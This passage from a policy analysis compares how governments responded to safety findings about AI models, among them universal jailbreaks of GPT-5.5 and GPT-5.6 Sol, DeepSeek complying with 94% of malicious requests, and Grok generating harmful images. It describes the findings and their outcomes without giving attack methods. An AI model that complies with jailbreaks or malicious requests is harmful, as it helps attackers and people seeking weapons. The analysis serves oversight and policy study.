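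Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited CAISI's results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. He does not appear to have restricted DeepSeek because of them, although his department can restrict technology from foreign adversaries and used that power in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program. A ban would have had limited effect, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without the company. CAISI also found these models less capable than the American models it tested, which made a jailbreak less useful to an attacker.

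DeepSeek can also have one of these problems without the other. A company that runs the model on its own computers sends no data to China, so the Italian authority's objection no longer applies, but the safeguards are still weak.

### The cases side by side

The table gives Fable 5 and DeepSeek two rows each, because different findings about them had different results.

| Case | Severity of the finding | Harm already visible | Source | Route | Developer's response | Legal power available | Action |
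|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Amazon's finding | Disputed | None known | Partner and investor | Anthropic, then a call to the Treasury Secretary | Disputed the danger; did not agree to withdraw the model | US export law, on doubtful grounds | Export order; models offline |
| Fable 5, UK AISI's finding | Broad for single questions, partial for long attacks | None known | Government testers | Anthropic, which published it | Released the model and disclosed the finding | None in Britain; US export law as above | None known |
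| GPT-5.5 | Universal in cyber | None known | Government testers | OpenAI, then the public | Changed its safeguards | As above | None known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Universal in cyber, repeatedly | None known | Government testers | OpenAI, before launch | Blocked the reported attacks | As above | Limited first release at US request, with no known link to the finding |
| Four chatbots | Largely viable attack plans; capability gain unmeasured | None known | GAO | A senator, then the public | Reported improvements | No clear US power | Hearing planned |
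| Grok's images | Serious, with no jailbreak needed | Yes, in public | Users, victims, outside researchers | Public posts and complaints | Tightened the feature in stages | Laws on online content | Blocks and investigations |
| DeepSeek, privacy | Unexplained use of personal data | Data collection under way | Regulators | Regulators' own questions | Denied that European law applied | Data-protection law | Italian order; pause in South Korean downloads |
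| DeepSeek, CAISI's tests | Complied with 94% of malicious requests | None known | Government testers | Published evaluation | None known | US powers over foreign technology | None known |

The severity of a finding is a poor predictor of whether it leads to restrictions. The universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol led to repairs, while a finding that Anthropic calls narrow led to two models being taken offline. If the officials' fears about Amazon's technique were right, it belongs among the most severe findings, but severity still would not explain why they did not restrict GPT-5.5.

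Visible harm explains the government response to Grok well, but it does not explain the response to Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks, but neither report seems to have led a government to restrict a particular model. Grok's images, by contrast, were public, and it was clear which product had made them.

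Government testers wrote five of the eight findings in the table, if GAO counts as one, but none of the five clearly led to a restriction. UK AISI and Amazon both reported findings on Fable 5 in the same month. UK AISI had more experience of jailbreaks than Amazon and no commercial interest in Anthropic, yet only Amazon's finding led to an order. The reason may be how UK AISI reports its findings rather than any official distrust of the institute. It sends them to the developer under a working arrangement, and the developer usually fixes something before anyone with the power to restrict the model gets involved.

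Legal power mostly affects what form an action takes, rather than whether a government acts. Italy used data-protection law to issue an order about data, and Lutnick used export law to issue an order about foreigners. The same export law was available when UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, but nobody used it.

Where officials asked a developer for a response, that response best predicts whether a restriction followed. Before each clear restriction, officials had made a demand or asked a question and found the company's answer inadequate. Amodei would not commit to withdrawing Fable 5 that afternoon, X and xAI pointed to their reporting tools, and DeepSeek told Italian officials that the law did not apply. OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of Sol, and no order followed. No official appears to have demanded anything from DeepSeek after CAISI's tests.

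A developer's bad response to a report isn't enough on its own to lead to restrictions. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from xAI, but he had written to the company rather than a regulator, so no official was waiting for an answer.

This pattern is partly circular, because a demand is already a step towards a restriction. Officials who have decided to act will also ask for more, allow less time and describe the reply as a refusal, which is what Anthropic says happened on 12 June. It would be more useful to know why officials made each demand. The reasons varied: public outrage about Grok, a routine privacy inquiry into DeepSeek, and a chief executive's call about Fable 5.

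The table also omits political factors, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Only one American order is available to study, so nobody can separate the effect of that dispute from the effect of Amodei's answer.

The table has only eight rows, and they aren't independent, since two models appear twice and UK AISI appears three times. A column filled in by coin toss would have a 1-in-256 chance of matching all eight yes-or-no outcomes. A match here is weaker evidence than those odds would imply, because whoever fills in the table already knows the outcomes and can describe a company's response as "tightened in stages" or "too slow" to fit them.

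The cases in the table are there because they made news, and restrictions make news much more reliably than repairs. UK AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, so for each finding in the table there are probably many that a developer quietly fixed. The table may also be missing some restrictions, because a company that agrees to a private request has little reason to announce it. A single case in which a developer openly refused an official's demand over a serious jailbreak and kept its model on sale would make the pattern look much weaker.
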